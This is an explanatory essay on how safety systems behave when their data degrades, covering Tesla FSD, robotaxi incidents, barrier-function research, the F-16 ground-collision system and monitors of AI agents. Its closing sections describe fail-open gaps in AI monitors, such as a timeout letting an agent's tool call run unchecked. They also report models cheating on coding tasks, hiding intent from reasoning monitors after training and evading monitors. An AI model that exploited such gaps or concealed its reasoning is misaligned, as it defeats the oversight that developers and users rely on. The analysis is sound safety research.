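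The death occurred in Arizona on 28 November 2023. According to IT之家's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026), a Chinese news report, Johna Story, 71, had got out of a car to direct traffic after a crash in sun glare. A Tesla using FSD then hit her at high speed.

NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not alert the driver until just before impact. While reviewing Tesla's answers, NHTSA found more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA believes there may be others, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for crashes with FSD engaged.

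Tesla submitted its report on the fatal crash in June 2024 and began work on an update to the detection software the next day. Tesla estimated that the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This implies that the other six would probably have happened anyway. The estimate can't be used to work out what share of dangerous conditions the update catches, because all nine cases are crashes, and nobody outside Tesla knows how often the software gave a timely warning and nothing happened.

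In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. The analysis now covers about 3.2 million vehicles. On 2 July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 detailed requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several concern the problems that any safety layer of this kind has to solve.

Recognising the condition, alerting the driver and disengaging all take time. Suppose the software takes one second to recognise fog and another to raise the alert, and the driver needs 2.5 seconds to start braking. At 105 km/h, the car travels 131 metres before it begins to slow, and another 71 metres before it stops. In fog, an alert triggered by an obstacle would come far too late, so the fog itself has to trigger the alert.

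NHTSA also asked Tesla why it changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024, and whether it had tested how this affected drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to intervene. NHTSA does not claim in the letter that the change contributed to any of the crashes, but it notes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired. A driver who is properly watching the road could miss a silent yellow message on a screen. Tesla's reasons are not public, though a manufacturer might have a good reason to quieten an alert that sounds too often.

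NHTSA also asked what Tesla had done to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had increased missed detections. It requested counts of correct and false detections, which would supply the missing denominator. On the same day, NHTSA closed a four-year-old investigation into Teslas that slowed down unexpectedly, citing the low demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). That decision suggests that the false slowdowns did less harm than many drivers feared, which may be a reason to accept more of them in fog.

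Tesla's defence is partly that it tells buyers FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. Tesla has also said that it updated its camera hardware and software, and in April 2025 it described a "direct photon-counting" method that it said eliminates the effect of glare. NHTSA had not yet learned when the update reached drivers or which cars had it. Chief executive Elon Musk argues that adding radar makes a car less safe, because the software then has to choose between the sensors when they conflict.

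That problem is real, but a conflict is evidence that one of the sensors is impaired, and a car can slow down without working out which one. Radar might not have saved Story, since many car radars of that period were poor at detecting pedestrians and stationary objects, but it would have given the car a source of information that sun glare does not affect. The driver is a weaker backup in glare or fog, because both impair human eyes as well as cameras.

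Some of Tesla's advertising also makes the argument from supervision harder to defend. In its letter, NHTSA lists Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" and a Tesla post claiming that it can drive in whiteouts, and asks whether they are accurate. NHTSA also asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", whose contents are not public. It considers the document particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

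Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. As of early December, there appears to be no public reply from Tesla and no published decision from NHTSA. Tesla settled with Story's family in June on undisclosed terms, so the evidence in that case will not come out at trial.

### When stopping creates a new danger

Even a perfect detector would not determine what the car should do next. Stopping in fog can be dangerous because the fog hides the stopped car from the drivers behind it. Suppose visibility is 40 metres and a driver approaches at 80 km/h, with the same one-second delay and firm braking as before. That driver needs 63 metres to stop and would hit a stationary car at about 60 km/h. If the car ahead is still moving at 31 km/h, the driver only has to slow to that speed, which uses up 29 metres of the gap and avoids a collision.

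An automated car on a motorway may be safer driving slowly to the next exit than stopping in its lane, as long as its remaining sensors work well enough for that speed. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two cases in which Teslas stopped on freeways before the impacts. According to the reported data, driver assistance was on, but that alone does not establish that it caused the stops.

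But moving out of the way can be worse than staying put. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before stopping. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and did not detect that she was under the car. The car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to about 7 miles an hour. She was seriously injured.

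Pulling over often makes sense after a minor collision, because it clears the lane and protects the passengers from traffic behind. But it requires more information than staying still, because the car must confirm that the route to the kerb is clear, including the space beneath the car. A crash is likely to damage sensors or put people where the sensors cannot detect them. The Cruise car had already reached a stable stop, then moved again because of a wrong diagnosis.

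California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to update their software so that the cars would stay in place after a crash like this one. It estimated that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

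On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left about 130,000 customers without electricity and many traffic lights dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sent so many requests for confirmation that some cars waited in the road for an answer and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service that evening.

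For a single car, waiting is a cautious way to fail closed. But the power cut made many cars wait at once, and they all depended on the same group of employees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 employees each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At 10 requests a minute, nobody waits long. At 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute, and after half an hour a new request has to wait 15 minutes. Testing one car at one dark junction would not reveal this delay.

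Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively and with fewer requests. This reduces the queue but returns more of the judgement to the car. The cars also depend on that information being correct, and they still need a rule for what to do when nobody answers a request.

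## How should an AI envelope enforcer adjust its limits as its estimates worsen?

Engineers have developed general mathematics for envelope enforcers that keep an AI-controlled machine further from danger as their estimates become less certain, much as a car might slow down when fog limits its sensors. This works only if the enforcer has a measure of how wrong its estimates could be and still has a safe action available after allowing for that error. In recent simulated tests, enforcers that widened their margins avoided collisions that a standard design did not, but one version was so restrictive that the robot usually got stuck.

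### An untrusted controller with a verified backup

A neural network that steers a robot from camera images is usually too complex for engineers to prove safe. Runtime assurance is a way to use it anyway. In the classic version, the Simplex architecture, the untrusted network runs the machine most of the time, with a much simpler, verified controller as a backup. A monitor tracks the machine's state and switches to the backup before it is too late for the backup to keep the machine safe. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, points out that nobody has to verify the network, because the safety guarantee depends on the backup and the switching rule.

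The monitor has to switch to the backup early enough for the backup to prevent a collision. If the backup brakes at 6 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 20² ÷ (2 × 6) = 33.3 metres to stop. If the monitor switches when an obstacle is 32 metres away, the car will hit it at 4 m/s even though the backup brakes as designed.

Simplex replaces the controller's command completely, while other enforcers, like the one Hobbs and colleagues describe, change it only as much as safety requires. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (Borquez and Fisac, 2026) describes both kinds with the same three parts, namely a fallback, a monitor that measures how much safety margin an action would leave, and a rule for intervening. It also distinguishes the enforcer's assumptions, such as a dry road, from the range of situations in which the network's training makes it reliable. If the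 enforcer's assumptions fail, it keeps intervening, but without any guarantee.

### The control barrier function

A control barrier function is a popular formula for this gradual kind of intervention. It gives every state of the machine a number *h*, the safety margin, which is negative when the state is unsafe. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, set out the condition that every command must meet. In a simple form, it is

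rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h

where γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The margin may shrink, but it must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller, and at zero it may not shrink at all. A machine that starts with a positive margin therefore never reaches a negative one. If the controller's command breaks this condition, the enforcer picks the closest command that meets it.

For the car, the margin is the distance *d* to the obstacle minus the stopping distance:

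h = d − v² ÷ (2a)

where *v* is the speed and *a* is the hardest available braking. For a stationary obstacle, and brakes that act at once, the condition becomes a limit on the car's acceleration *u*:

u ≤ a × (γ × h ÷ v − 1)

If the obstacle is 50 metres away, the margin is 50 − 33.3 = 16.7 metres. With γ set to 2 per second, the limit is 6 × (2 × 16.7 ÷ 20 − 1) = 4 m/s², so the car may keep its speed or accelerate. When the margin reaches zero, the limit is −6 m/s², which means full braking.

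### Allowing for a known error

The formula needs the true distance, but the car has only a measurement. Dean and colleagues assume that the designer can bound the measurement error. The enforcer then permits a command only if it would be safe in every state that fits the measurement. For the car, this means subtracting the largest possible error from the measured distance. The table shows the result when the sensor reports an obstacle at 50 metres.

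| Largest possible error | Nearest possible obstacle | Margin h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 50 m | 16.7 m | 4 m/s² |
| 5 m | 45 m | 11.7 m | 1 m/s² |
| 20 m | 30 m | −3.3 m | −8 m/s² |

The car has room to continue if the error is at most 5 metres, but if it could be as large as 20 metres, the obstacle may be closer than the stopping distance and the car has to brake immediately. The formula then gives a required deceleration of 8 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver. If the obstacle is 30 metres away, the car hits it at about 6 m/s even under full braking. It could have stopped in time from just under 19 m/s, which is another reason to start slowing down while the uncertainty is still growing.

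For more complicated machines, checking every possible state is too difficult, so Dean and colleagues subtract a penalty proportional to the error bound. Part of the penalty grows with the strength of the command, because uncertainty about the machine's state may also make the effect of a hard swerve uncertain. Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) combined the method with backup manoeuvres and demonstrated it on a real Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera.

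The guarantee holds only if the error bound is correct. Suppose the designer states a bound of 5 metres, but the true error is 20, so an obstacle at 30 metres appears at 50. The enforcer treats the obstacle as at least 45 metres away and lets the car continue. It later slows the car to stop 15 metres beyond the real obstacle, so the car hits the obstacle at about 13 m/s, or nearly 50 km/h. The enforcer applied its formula correctly, and its calculated margin was never negative.

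The proof also assumes that each measurement corresponds to only one possible state. This is reasonable for a clear image of a single obstacle, but thick fog can look the same with or without a pedestrian in it, so no small error bound covers that case.

### Letting the margin grow with uncertainty

A fixed error margin large enough for fog would make a car needlessly slow in clear weather. In *ATOM-CBF*, Yun and Azizan (2025) therefore let the margin vary with the perception network's uncertainty. They run the network on familiar data with known answers, give each input an uncertainty score, and find the largest ratio of the network's error to its score. In use, the enforcer multiplies the current score by this ratio to get its error margin. If the ratio were half a metre per point, a score of 10 would give the 5-metre margin in the car example, and a score of 40 the 20-metre one.

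Yun and Azizan tried two ways of producing the score. The first trains several copies of the network from different starting points and measures how much their outputs differ. The second, called SCOD, uses a single network and compares its response to a new input with its responses to the training data.

In the first test, a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car drove towards a goal behind an obstacle. Its network had learned from lidar scans of small circular obstacles, and with the standard enforcer the car always reached the goal when the obstacle was one of these. Yun and Azizan then ran each enforcer 1,000 times with much larger squares, triangles and stars as obstacles.

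| Enforcer | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard barrier function | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| ATOM-CBF with SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| ATOM-CBF with several networks | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

In the second test, the controller of a simulated four-legged robot with a camera deliberately steered it at an obstacle. The network had learned from high-contrast scenes with a sphere. When the researchers replaced the sphere with a cube and washed out the image to imitate dense fog, the standard enforcer collided in 97 of 100 runs, compared with 2% in familiar scenes. Both versions of ATOM-CBF avoided every collision. The robot had no destination, so the test did not measure how much useful movement the wider margins would have allowed.

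The version with SCOD had the best results, but its margin was not a true error bound. In the racing test, the true distance fell within its predicted range only 21% of the time. The mathematical guarantee therefore did not apply, and the evidence for its safety comes from the test runs. Zero collisions in 1,000 runs is consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 0.4%, and that estimate applies only to obstacles like those tested.

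The size of the margin also depended on a few unusual calibration examples. Yun and Azizan discarded inputs whose uncertainty score was more than one standard deviation from the average, because dividing an ordinary error by a tiny score produces an enormous ratio. When they kept inputs up to five standard deviations away, the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 96.1% to 28.3%, and all the rest got stuck. A designer can tune this cutoff in simulation, but tuning it until the robot performs well may also remove examples that would have made the robot cautious enough elsewhere.

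A deeper objection is that the uncertainty score may be unreliable when the perception network meets something new, which is when the enforcer needs it. The scores in these tests separated familiar from unfamiliar input very well, but ordinary confidence scores often fail to do so, as Li and colleagues found with image classifiers. Yun and Azizan acknowledge that the safety of their method depends on detecting unfamiliar input. Even if the score rises in fog, it may not rise enough, because the ratio between score and error comes from familiar data.

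### Adjusting to the controller's confidence

An enforcer can also become more cautious when the controller's inputs are unfamiliar, even if the enforcer's own estimates seem fine. Borquez and Fisac tested this in October 2026 with a simulated racing car. A separate network learned to compress and reconstruct the controller's lidar scans. When it reconstructed a scan badly, the scan was probably unlike the training data, so the enforcer lowered its confidence in the controller.

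The confidence sets γ, the constant in the barrier condition. In this version, γ is the largest fraction of the margin that the car may lose in one time step. It ranged from 0.08 at no confidence to 0.55 at full confidence. With a margin of 10 metres, the car could lose up to 0.8 metres in the next step at no confidence and up to 5.5 metres at full confidence.

The controller had trained only on gentle left-hand corners, and the test tracks had sharp corners in both directions. Borquez and Fisac ran 60 laps per method with normal tyre grip and another 60 with grip reduced by about 40%. The enforcer received no information about the change and kept assuming normal grip.

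| Enforcer | Crashes, normal grip | Lap time, normal grip | Crashes, low grip | Lap time, low grip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | none finished |
| Always cautious | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Always permissive | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Adjusted to confidence | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

The adjustable enforcer was as safe as the always-cautious one and slightly faster. But the confidence score cannot detect grip. The score worked here because the unfamiliar corners were also the sharp ones, where low grip is most dangerous. On a familiar corner with a patch of ice, the score would probably stay high and the enforcer would stay permissive. The always-cautious enforcer did not depend on this coincidence, and it added only about a second a lap. Borquez and Fisac call their results preliminary and expect larger gains for general-purpose robots, whose competence varies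 more from task to task.

### Carrying the error through to the alarm

Monitors can allow for measurement error too. *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tracks every state consistent with its measurements and their stated error bounds. It raises an alarm if any of those states breaks a safety rule. As long as the bounds are correct, it cannot miss a violation.

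Tracking the set of possible states causes false alarms, and some of them come from approximating that set. Each new measurement makes the set harder to describe, so the monitor must regularly replace it with a simpler shape that encloses it. The simpler shape includes some states that the measurements have ruled out, and an alarm triggered by one of those states is false.

Krsmanović and colleagues simulated a robot arm with five joints that had to stay out of a forbidden area. They tested four standard methods of simplifying the set, each used alone, against a program that chooses one of the four at each step. With one typical limit on the set's complexity, the best single method raised false alarms in 29.68% of the harmless cases, while most versions of the program did so in about 1.8%. No version missed a violation in about 700,000 checks. A small neural network could choose the method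 fast enough on a cheap computer, and its bad choices can only cause extra false alarms.

The comparison was with a monitor that never simplifies its set, so the 1.8% leaves out false alarms caused by measurement errors. Even so, a large share of false interventions may come from crude calculations, which designers can improve without buying a better sensor.

### Delayed, noisy and missing data

*Dual Stress* (Chahine, Abanes et al., 2026) tests how a monitor performs when its data gets worse. A simulated car plans its path by solving an optimisation problem 20 times a second, with barrier conditions that keep it away from other cars. The solution includes a number for each condition that indicates how much better the plan could be if that condition were slightly looser. The sum of these numbers is called "dual stress", and a high sum means that it is hard for the car to avoid a collision.

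This differs from being close to another car. In six pairs of scenes, a car cut in front the same way, but the next lane was open in one scene of each pair and blocked in the other. Stress stayed at zero when the lane was open and rose to about 14 when it was blocked.

The main test had 2,000 new scenarios with six cars crossing the road. In 309 of them, the car had a crash that braking could have prevented. The stress alarm warned in time in 69% of these cases, compared with 47% for a set of 15 alarms based on distance, closing speed and similar measurements. Chahine and colleagues had tuned both to raise false alarms in at most 10% of harmless training scenarios. They then repeated all the scenarios with worse data and the same alarm thresholds.

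| Data | Crashes that braking could have prevented | Share caught only by the stress alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 309 | 27.5% |
| 50 ms delay | 578 | 25.4% |
| 100 ms delay | 969 | 19.8% |
| Noise | 289 | 25.6% |
| 5% of readings missing | 334 | 26.3% |
| 100 ms delay, noise and missing readings | 1,066 | 17.0% |

A sensing delay of a tenth of a second tripled the number of preventable crashes, while moderate noise and occasional missing readings made little difference. The car normally drives at 3 m/s, so it travels 30 centimetres in that time, half the distance it tries to keep from other cars. An enforcer could treat a known delay as a position error equal to the delay multiplied by the closing speed, and widen its margin by that amount. For two full-size cars approaching each other at 20 m/s each, a tenth of a second would add 4 metres to the margin.

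With the worst data, the simpler alarms caught 308 crashes that the stress alarm missed, up from 18 with normal data, while the stress alarm caught 181 that they missed. That is a good reason to keep a crude monitor alongside a sophisticated one. However, Chahine and colleagues give no false-alarm rates for the degraded data, and either kind of alarm may have raised many more false alarms.

The stress alarm also has a weakness that can appear when the danger is greatest. If the planner cannot find any path that satisfies its conditions, it produces no new numbers, so the monitor holds the last valid value.

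### When a wider margin does not help

If the margin grows large enough, no command satisfies the barrier condition. Dean and colleagues, Yun and Azizan, and Chahine and colleagues handle this by letting the enforcer break the condition, with a large mathematical penalty for doing so. The enforcer can then always produce a command, but one that breaks the condition has no guarantee. A designer should at least make the enforcer record and report each violation.

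The harm from excessive caution also varies between machines. A small robot that gets stuck in front of a star-shaped obstacle only wastes time. An aircraft or a car on a motorway cannot always stop safely, so its margin needs an upper limit, beyond which the enforcer switches to a backup.

The backup may need the same sensors as the enforcer. In Borquez and Fisac's car, the fallback is to brake while steering straight, fully left or fully right. The enforcer chooses among the three by using the lidar to measure how much room each would leave. If the lidar fails, the car can still brake, but the enforcer can no longer detect which direction is clear. A backup for lidar failure could instead brake gently along a path that the car had already checked.

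Detecting a fault also takes time. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on how automated vehicles prepare for faults and surprises, and found that researchers mostly handle internal faults with methods that start once the vehicle has observed the fault or reliably inferred it. In the car example with a 5-metre error bound, the car has 11.7 metres to spare, which it covers in less than 0.6 seconds at 20 m/s. If the software needs a full second to confirm that a sensor has failed, it will react too late.

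The alternative is to plan for both possibilities before knowing which is true. Zheng and colleagues describe planners that do this for other drivers. If a car ahead might cut in, the planner chooses a path that works either way until the other driver's intention becomes clear. An enforcer could treat a suspected sensor fault the same way and slow down just enough to be able to stop if the suspicion is right. This loses some speed whenever the suspicion is wrong, but much less than a full stop would.

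Some readings may be wrong by any amount, so no error bound applies to them. Al-Eryani proves when a monitor can still make the switching decision. If up to *q* measurement channels may be corrupt and the others have no noise, the monitor must be able to work out the safety-relevant part of the state after any 2*q* channels are removed. Three direct readings of the same quantity meet this condition for one corrupt channel, because one reading is left after removing two. They don't meet it for two corrupt channels, which is why two frozen vanes could defeat the three-sensor check on the Lufthansa A321.

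### Automatic ground collision avoidance

All the tests above except the Segway experiment were simulations. The best evidence from regular use comes from a much simpler enforcer, the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which saved the unconscious F-16 student in 2016. It overrides a human pilot, but it has the same structure as Simplex, with an untrusted controller, a monitor and a fixed recovery manoeuvre.

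*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) explains why the Air Force wanted an enforcer. Earlier systems only warned the pilot, and they had to warn early enough for the pilot to react. This produced so many needless warnings that pilots learned to ignore them. Pilots also missed warnings when they were overloaded, disoriented or unconscious. An automatic system can wait until the pilot no longer has time to avoid the ground, when far fewer harmless situations still look dangerous.

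The system works in four steps:

1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up at 5 g.
2. It uses the aircraft's position to look up the terrain ahead on a digital map, and takes the highest point in each strip of ground.
3. It checks whether the predicted path touches this terrain profile.
4. If it does, the flight-control computer carries out the recovery and then returns control to the pilot.

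The first version, in the 1980s, used a radar altimeter, which measured the height above the ground directly below but could not detect a mountain ahead. A terrain map solved that problem but made the system depend on an accurate position. *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, an article from the Air Force Research Laboratory, confirms that the current system relies on GPS and a terrain database.

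Griffin and colleagues list three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the mission, and prevent collisions. If a recovery might harm the aircraft or stop the pilot from carrying out the mission, the system must become inactive. The computer that commands the recovery has redundant channels, but some of the equipment that supplies its data may not. Integrity monitors therefore check the health of the whole system to determine whether an automatic recovery would be safe.

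Auto GCAS therefore fails open when its data is unreliable. This is reasonable while the pilot can fly, because real ground collisions are rare and a false 5 g pull-up close to another aircraft could cause an accident. Widening the margin whenever the aircraft's position became less certain would also bring back the needless interventions that made pilots distrust the old warnings.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* page credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and estimates that it can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page counts 12 saves involving 13 pilots, presumably as of a different date. Both organisations developed the system, and their totals leave out false recoveries and the time it spent inactive, so they don't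 measure how often it intervenes wrongly or leaves a pilot unprotected.

An F-16 crash in South Korea on 6 May 2023 showed a limit of failing open. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the aircraft had a partial electrical failure 11 seconds after take-off. In less than 30 seconds, essential systems began to fail, including Auto GCAS and the inertial navigation system that displays the aircraft's heading and its position relative to the horizon. Air Force Times' *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea* (2024) adds that the pilot was flying through thick cloud. He ejected safely.

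The power failure disabled both Auto GCAS and the pilot's main instruments when he could not see the ground. A working Auto GCAS might not have saved the aircraft. The aircraft needed an independently powered source of attitude information and a pilot who knew at once to use it, and a wider margin would not have helped.

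## What should a monitor of AI models do when it cannot see?

The F-16's ground-collision system fails open because a pilot can usually still fly the aircraft. Companies that monitor AI models must also choose whether their monitors fail open or closed, often with no person ready to take over. When the check fails, four of the five products compared here let unchecked text or actions through by default, while the fifth, Claude Code, blocks the action.

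### What the monitors read

A content filter reads the user's prompt and the model's reply. A monitor of an agent also reads the agent's tool calls (requests to run a command, send a message or change a file) and sometimes logs of what happened next. Some monitors also read the reasoning that many models write before they act.

Designers disagree about how much information a monitor should receive. According to Microsoft, Copilot Studio, its tool for building company agents, can send an outside monitor the chat history, the results of earlier tool calls and the agent's reason for choosing a tool. Anthropic withholds tool results and the agent's explanations from its auto mode classifier. A monitor that receives this material can check what the agent found, but it is also exposed to hostile text in the results and persuasive excuses from the agent. Anthropic's classifier avoids that risk but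 has less evidence to use in its checks.

| Failure | What the monitor receives | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Outage or timeout | Nothing, or it returns no verdict | Set a time limit for every check |
| Truncated input | A shorter conversation that reads normally | Record every cut |
| Missing logs | A record with gaps | Count the actions that should be in it |
| Unfamiliar content | Complete text that it may misjudge | Test on rare and invented cases |
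| Reasoning that hides the motive | Fluent text without the real reason | Compare the reasoning with the behaviour |

Shortening a conversation can remove a safety instruction without leaving a trace. If a user tells Claude Code "don't push", the classifier blocks it from uploading its changes. But the classifier finds this instruction by rereading the conversation at each check, and Anthropic warns that the instruction can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation to save space. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which the software enforces without consulting the conversation.

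Gaps in coverage can be just as hard to notice. In Claude Code's Code Mode, the agent writes a program that makes several tool calls. The classifier reviews the program once, before it runs, and doesn't review the calls inside it.

Unfamiliar content is harder to prepare for because dangerous cases are rare. A monitor can do well on months of ordinary work that includes almost nothing it was meant to stop. OpenAI found that its internal traffic contains too few dangerous cases to test the reviewer it uses for Codex, its coding agent, so it adds artificial ones.

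Sometimes the missing information is easy to identify, and the monitor can request it. If an agent tries to delete a folder whose name is stored in a variable, and nothing in the conversation shows what the variable contains, Claude Code's classifier blocks the command by default. The agent can then write out the full path and try again. Before commands that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code also checks for such work directly and gives the classifier the result, so the classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's account.

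### Which products fail open?

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, passes prompts and replies through a filter for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered. The application receives the model's reply with code 200, the standard web code for success, and a field in the response contains the message "The contents are not filtered". When the filter rejects a prompt, the application receives an error code, which a programmer is unlikely to miss. Microsoft advises developers to check for the message, which lets an application withhold an unfiltered reply. An application that checks only for code 200 will show the reply as if it had passed the filter.

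Google's equivalent, Model Armor, gives the application less information. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips the screening and continues if Model Armor isn't available in the region, is temporarily unreachable, or has an internal error. Some set-up mistakes do make the request fail with an error, such as a customer's screening template missing from the region. Promptfoo, a maker of testing tools, points out in its guide *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* that a normal reply therefore doesn't prove that the screening ran. Developers have to find skipped checks in the logs, or call the screening service themselves and wait for its answer.

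Copilot Studio applies the same default to actions. Its outside monitor has one second to allow or block each tool call. If no answer arrives in time, the agent "assumes approval", in Microsoft's words, though administrators can choose to block the call instead. The feature was still in preview in early 2026. One second is short for a monitor that has to read a chat history, so timeouts could be most common in the long, complicated sessions where a check is most useful. Anyone who can slow the monitor down could also get a tool call through.

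OpenAI's Guardrails library adds checks to applications that developers build. If a check cannot run, the library by default reports that it found no problem. OpenAI's example is an invalid model name. Unlike an outage, which ends by itself, a misspelt name would disable the check on every request until somebody noticed. A stricter setting raises an error instead. The documentation at OpenAI's newer address describes the same lenient default and calls it "Fail-Safe". It isn't fail-safe in Stolte and colleagues' terms, because the application carries on as if the check had passed.

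| Product | Default when the check fails | How the caller can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI filter | Reply goes through | Message inside a successful response |
| Google Model Armor | Request continues | Logs |
| Copilot Studio outside monitor | Tool runs after one second | No notice described for a timeout |
| OpenAI Guardrails | Application continues | Same "not triggered" value as a clean check |
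| Claude Code auto mode | Action does not run | Message to the agent, line on the user's screen |

Failing open is easier to defend for chat than for actions. Suppose, with invented numbers, an outage affects 100,000 requests and the filter normally blocks 1 in 1,000. Failing open releases about 100 replies that the filter would have blocked, while failing closed withholds 99,900 acceptable ones. By the decision rule for degraded sensors, failing closed is worthwhile only if releasing a bad reply does at least about 1,000 times as much harm as withholding an acceptable one. An insult probably doesn't do that much harm, but detailed help with a weapon might, as might a tool call that deletes a company's records. The 1-in-1,000 rate also holds only if people behave as usual during the outage, which is unlikely once someone with bad intentions has noticed it.

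Whatever the default, a failed check should return its own value, distinct from both "safe" and "unsafe". Azure's filter does this, so each developer can decide how to handle a failed check. By default, Guardrails returns the same value for "not checked" and "no problem found", so a developer who reads only that value can't handle the two cases differently.

### How Claude Code handles a missing verdict

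Claude Code's response depends on why the verdict is missing. According to Anthropic:

- If the classifier is overloaded, unreachable or too slow, the action doesn't run. The agent receives the cause, where Claude Code can determine it, and usually tries again.
- If the classifier's answer is unreadable, the action doesn't run, and a second attempt usually works.
- If a separate safety filter refuses to let the classifier read the conversation, trying again is useless. Claude Code tells the agent to move on to other tasks.
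- If the conversation is too long to check and Claude Code cannot shorten it, the user gets a request to approve the action. If no user is present, the action doesn't run.
- If another program alters the command after the review, Claude Code can refuse to run it, because the review no longer covers it.

In the third and fifth cases, Claude Code tells the agent that the refusal isn't a judgement that the action is unsafe. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar message in Codex, which reports timeouts separately from refusals. The distinction matters because an agent should look for a safer method after a real refusal, but after a timeout the original method may have been fine.

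During an outage, Claude Code can still read files and make most edits in the project folder because it doesn't send these actions to the classifier, while commands and network access wait. When Anthropic's servers do the checking as part of the agent's own requests, Claude Code stops after ten responses in a row without a verdict. An earlier version kept refusing actions but never stopped, so an agent could retry indefinitely.

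One part of the system fails open. When an agent delegates a task to a second agent, the classifier reviews the second agent's work after it finishes. If the classifier is unavailable then, the first agent still receives the second agent's report, with a note to verify the work before acting on it. The classifier should already have checked the second agent's riskier actions one by one, so the loss of protection is limited. But the warning goes to another model, and a person may never read it.

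In an interactive session, the user sees a dim line under the action stating that the check had no usable answer. Older versions showed a red error. The quieter notice makes sense for a fault that usually clears in seconds, but less so for one that lasts an hour.

### Can a monitor still rely on written reasoning?

An agent's written reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that a second language model could read agents' reasoning and catch them exploiting loopholes. In the accompanying paper, a monitor that read the reasoning caught 95% of systematic cheating on coding tasks, compared with 60% for one that read only the actions. A monitor that loses access to the reasoning can therefore miss many problems it would otherwise have caught.

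Training can easily make a model's written reasoning less useful to a monitor. When OpenAI penalised models in training for "bad thoughts", most of the misbehaviour continued, but the models stopped writing down their intent. The monitor still received fluent, relevant text, much as the flight computers on Lufthansa 1829 kept receiving a normal-looking angle from frozen vanes. Developers who want to monitor the reasoning therefore have a strong reason not to penalise it in training.

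One of the two main ways researchers measure the readability of reasoning is to plant something that could influence the model's answer and check whether its reasoning mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and selected the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. These figures may understate how often reasoning would reveal serious misbehaviour, because a model can follow a hint without working anything out but may need to write out the steps of a complicated plan.

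The other way is to test how well a monitor does when it can read the model's reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it catches by the share of harmless cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning (training by reward), in the amounts used at the time, had not made reasoning much harder to monitor.

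Newer evidence is less reassuring. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, reports that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, 2026). The model also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. This makes the tests harder to interpret, because a model may write differently when it doesn't expect scrutiny. The 2025 and 2026 results come from different models and tests, so they don't form a single trend, but they make it unsafe to assume that last year's monitor works as well on this year's model.

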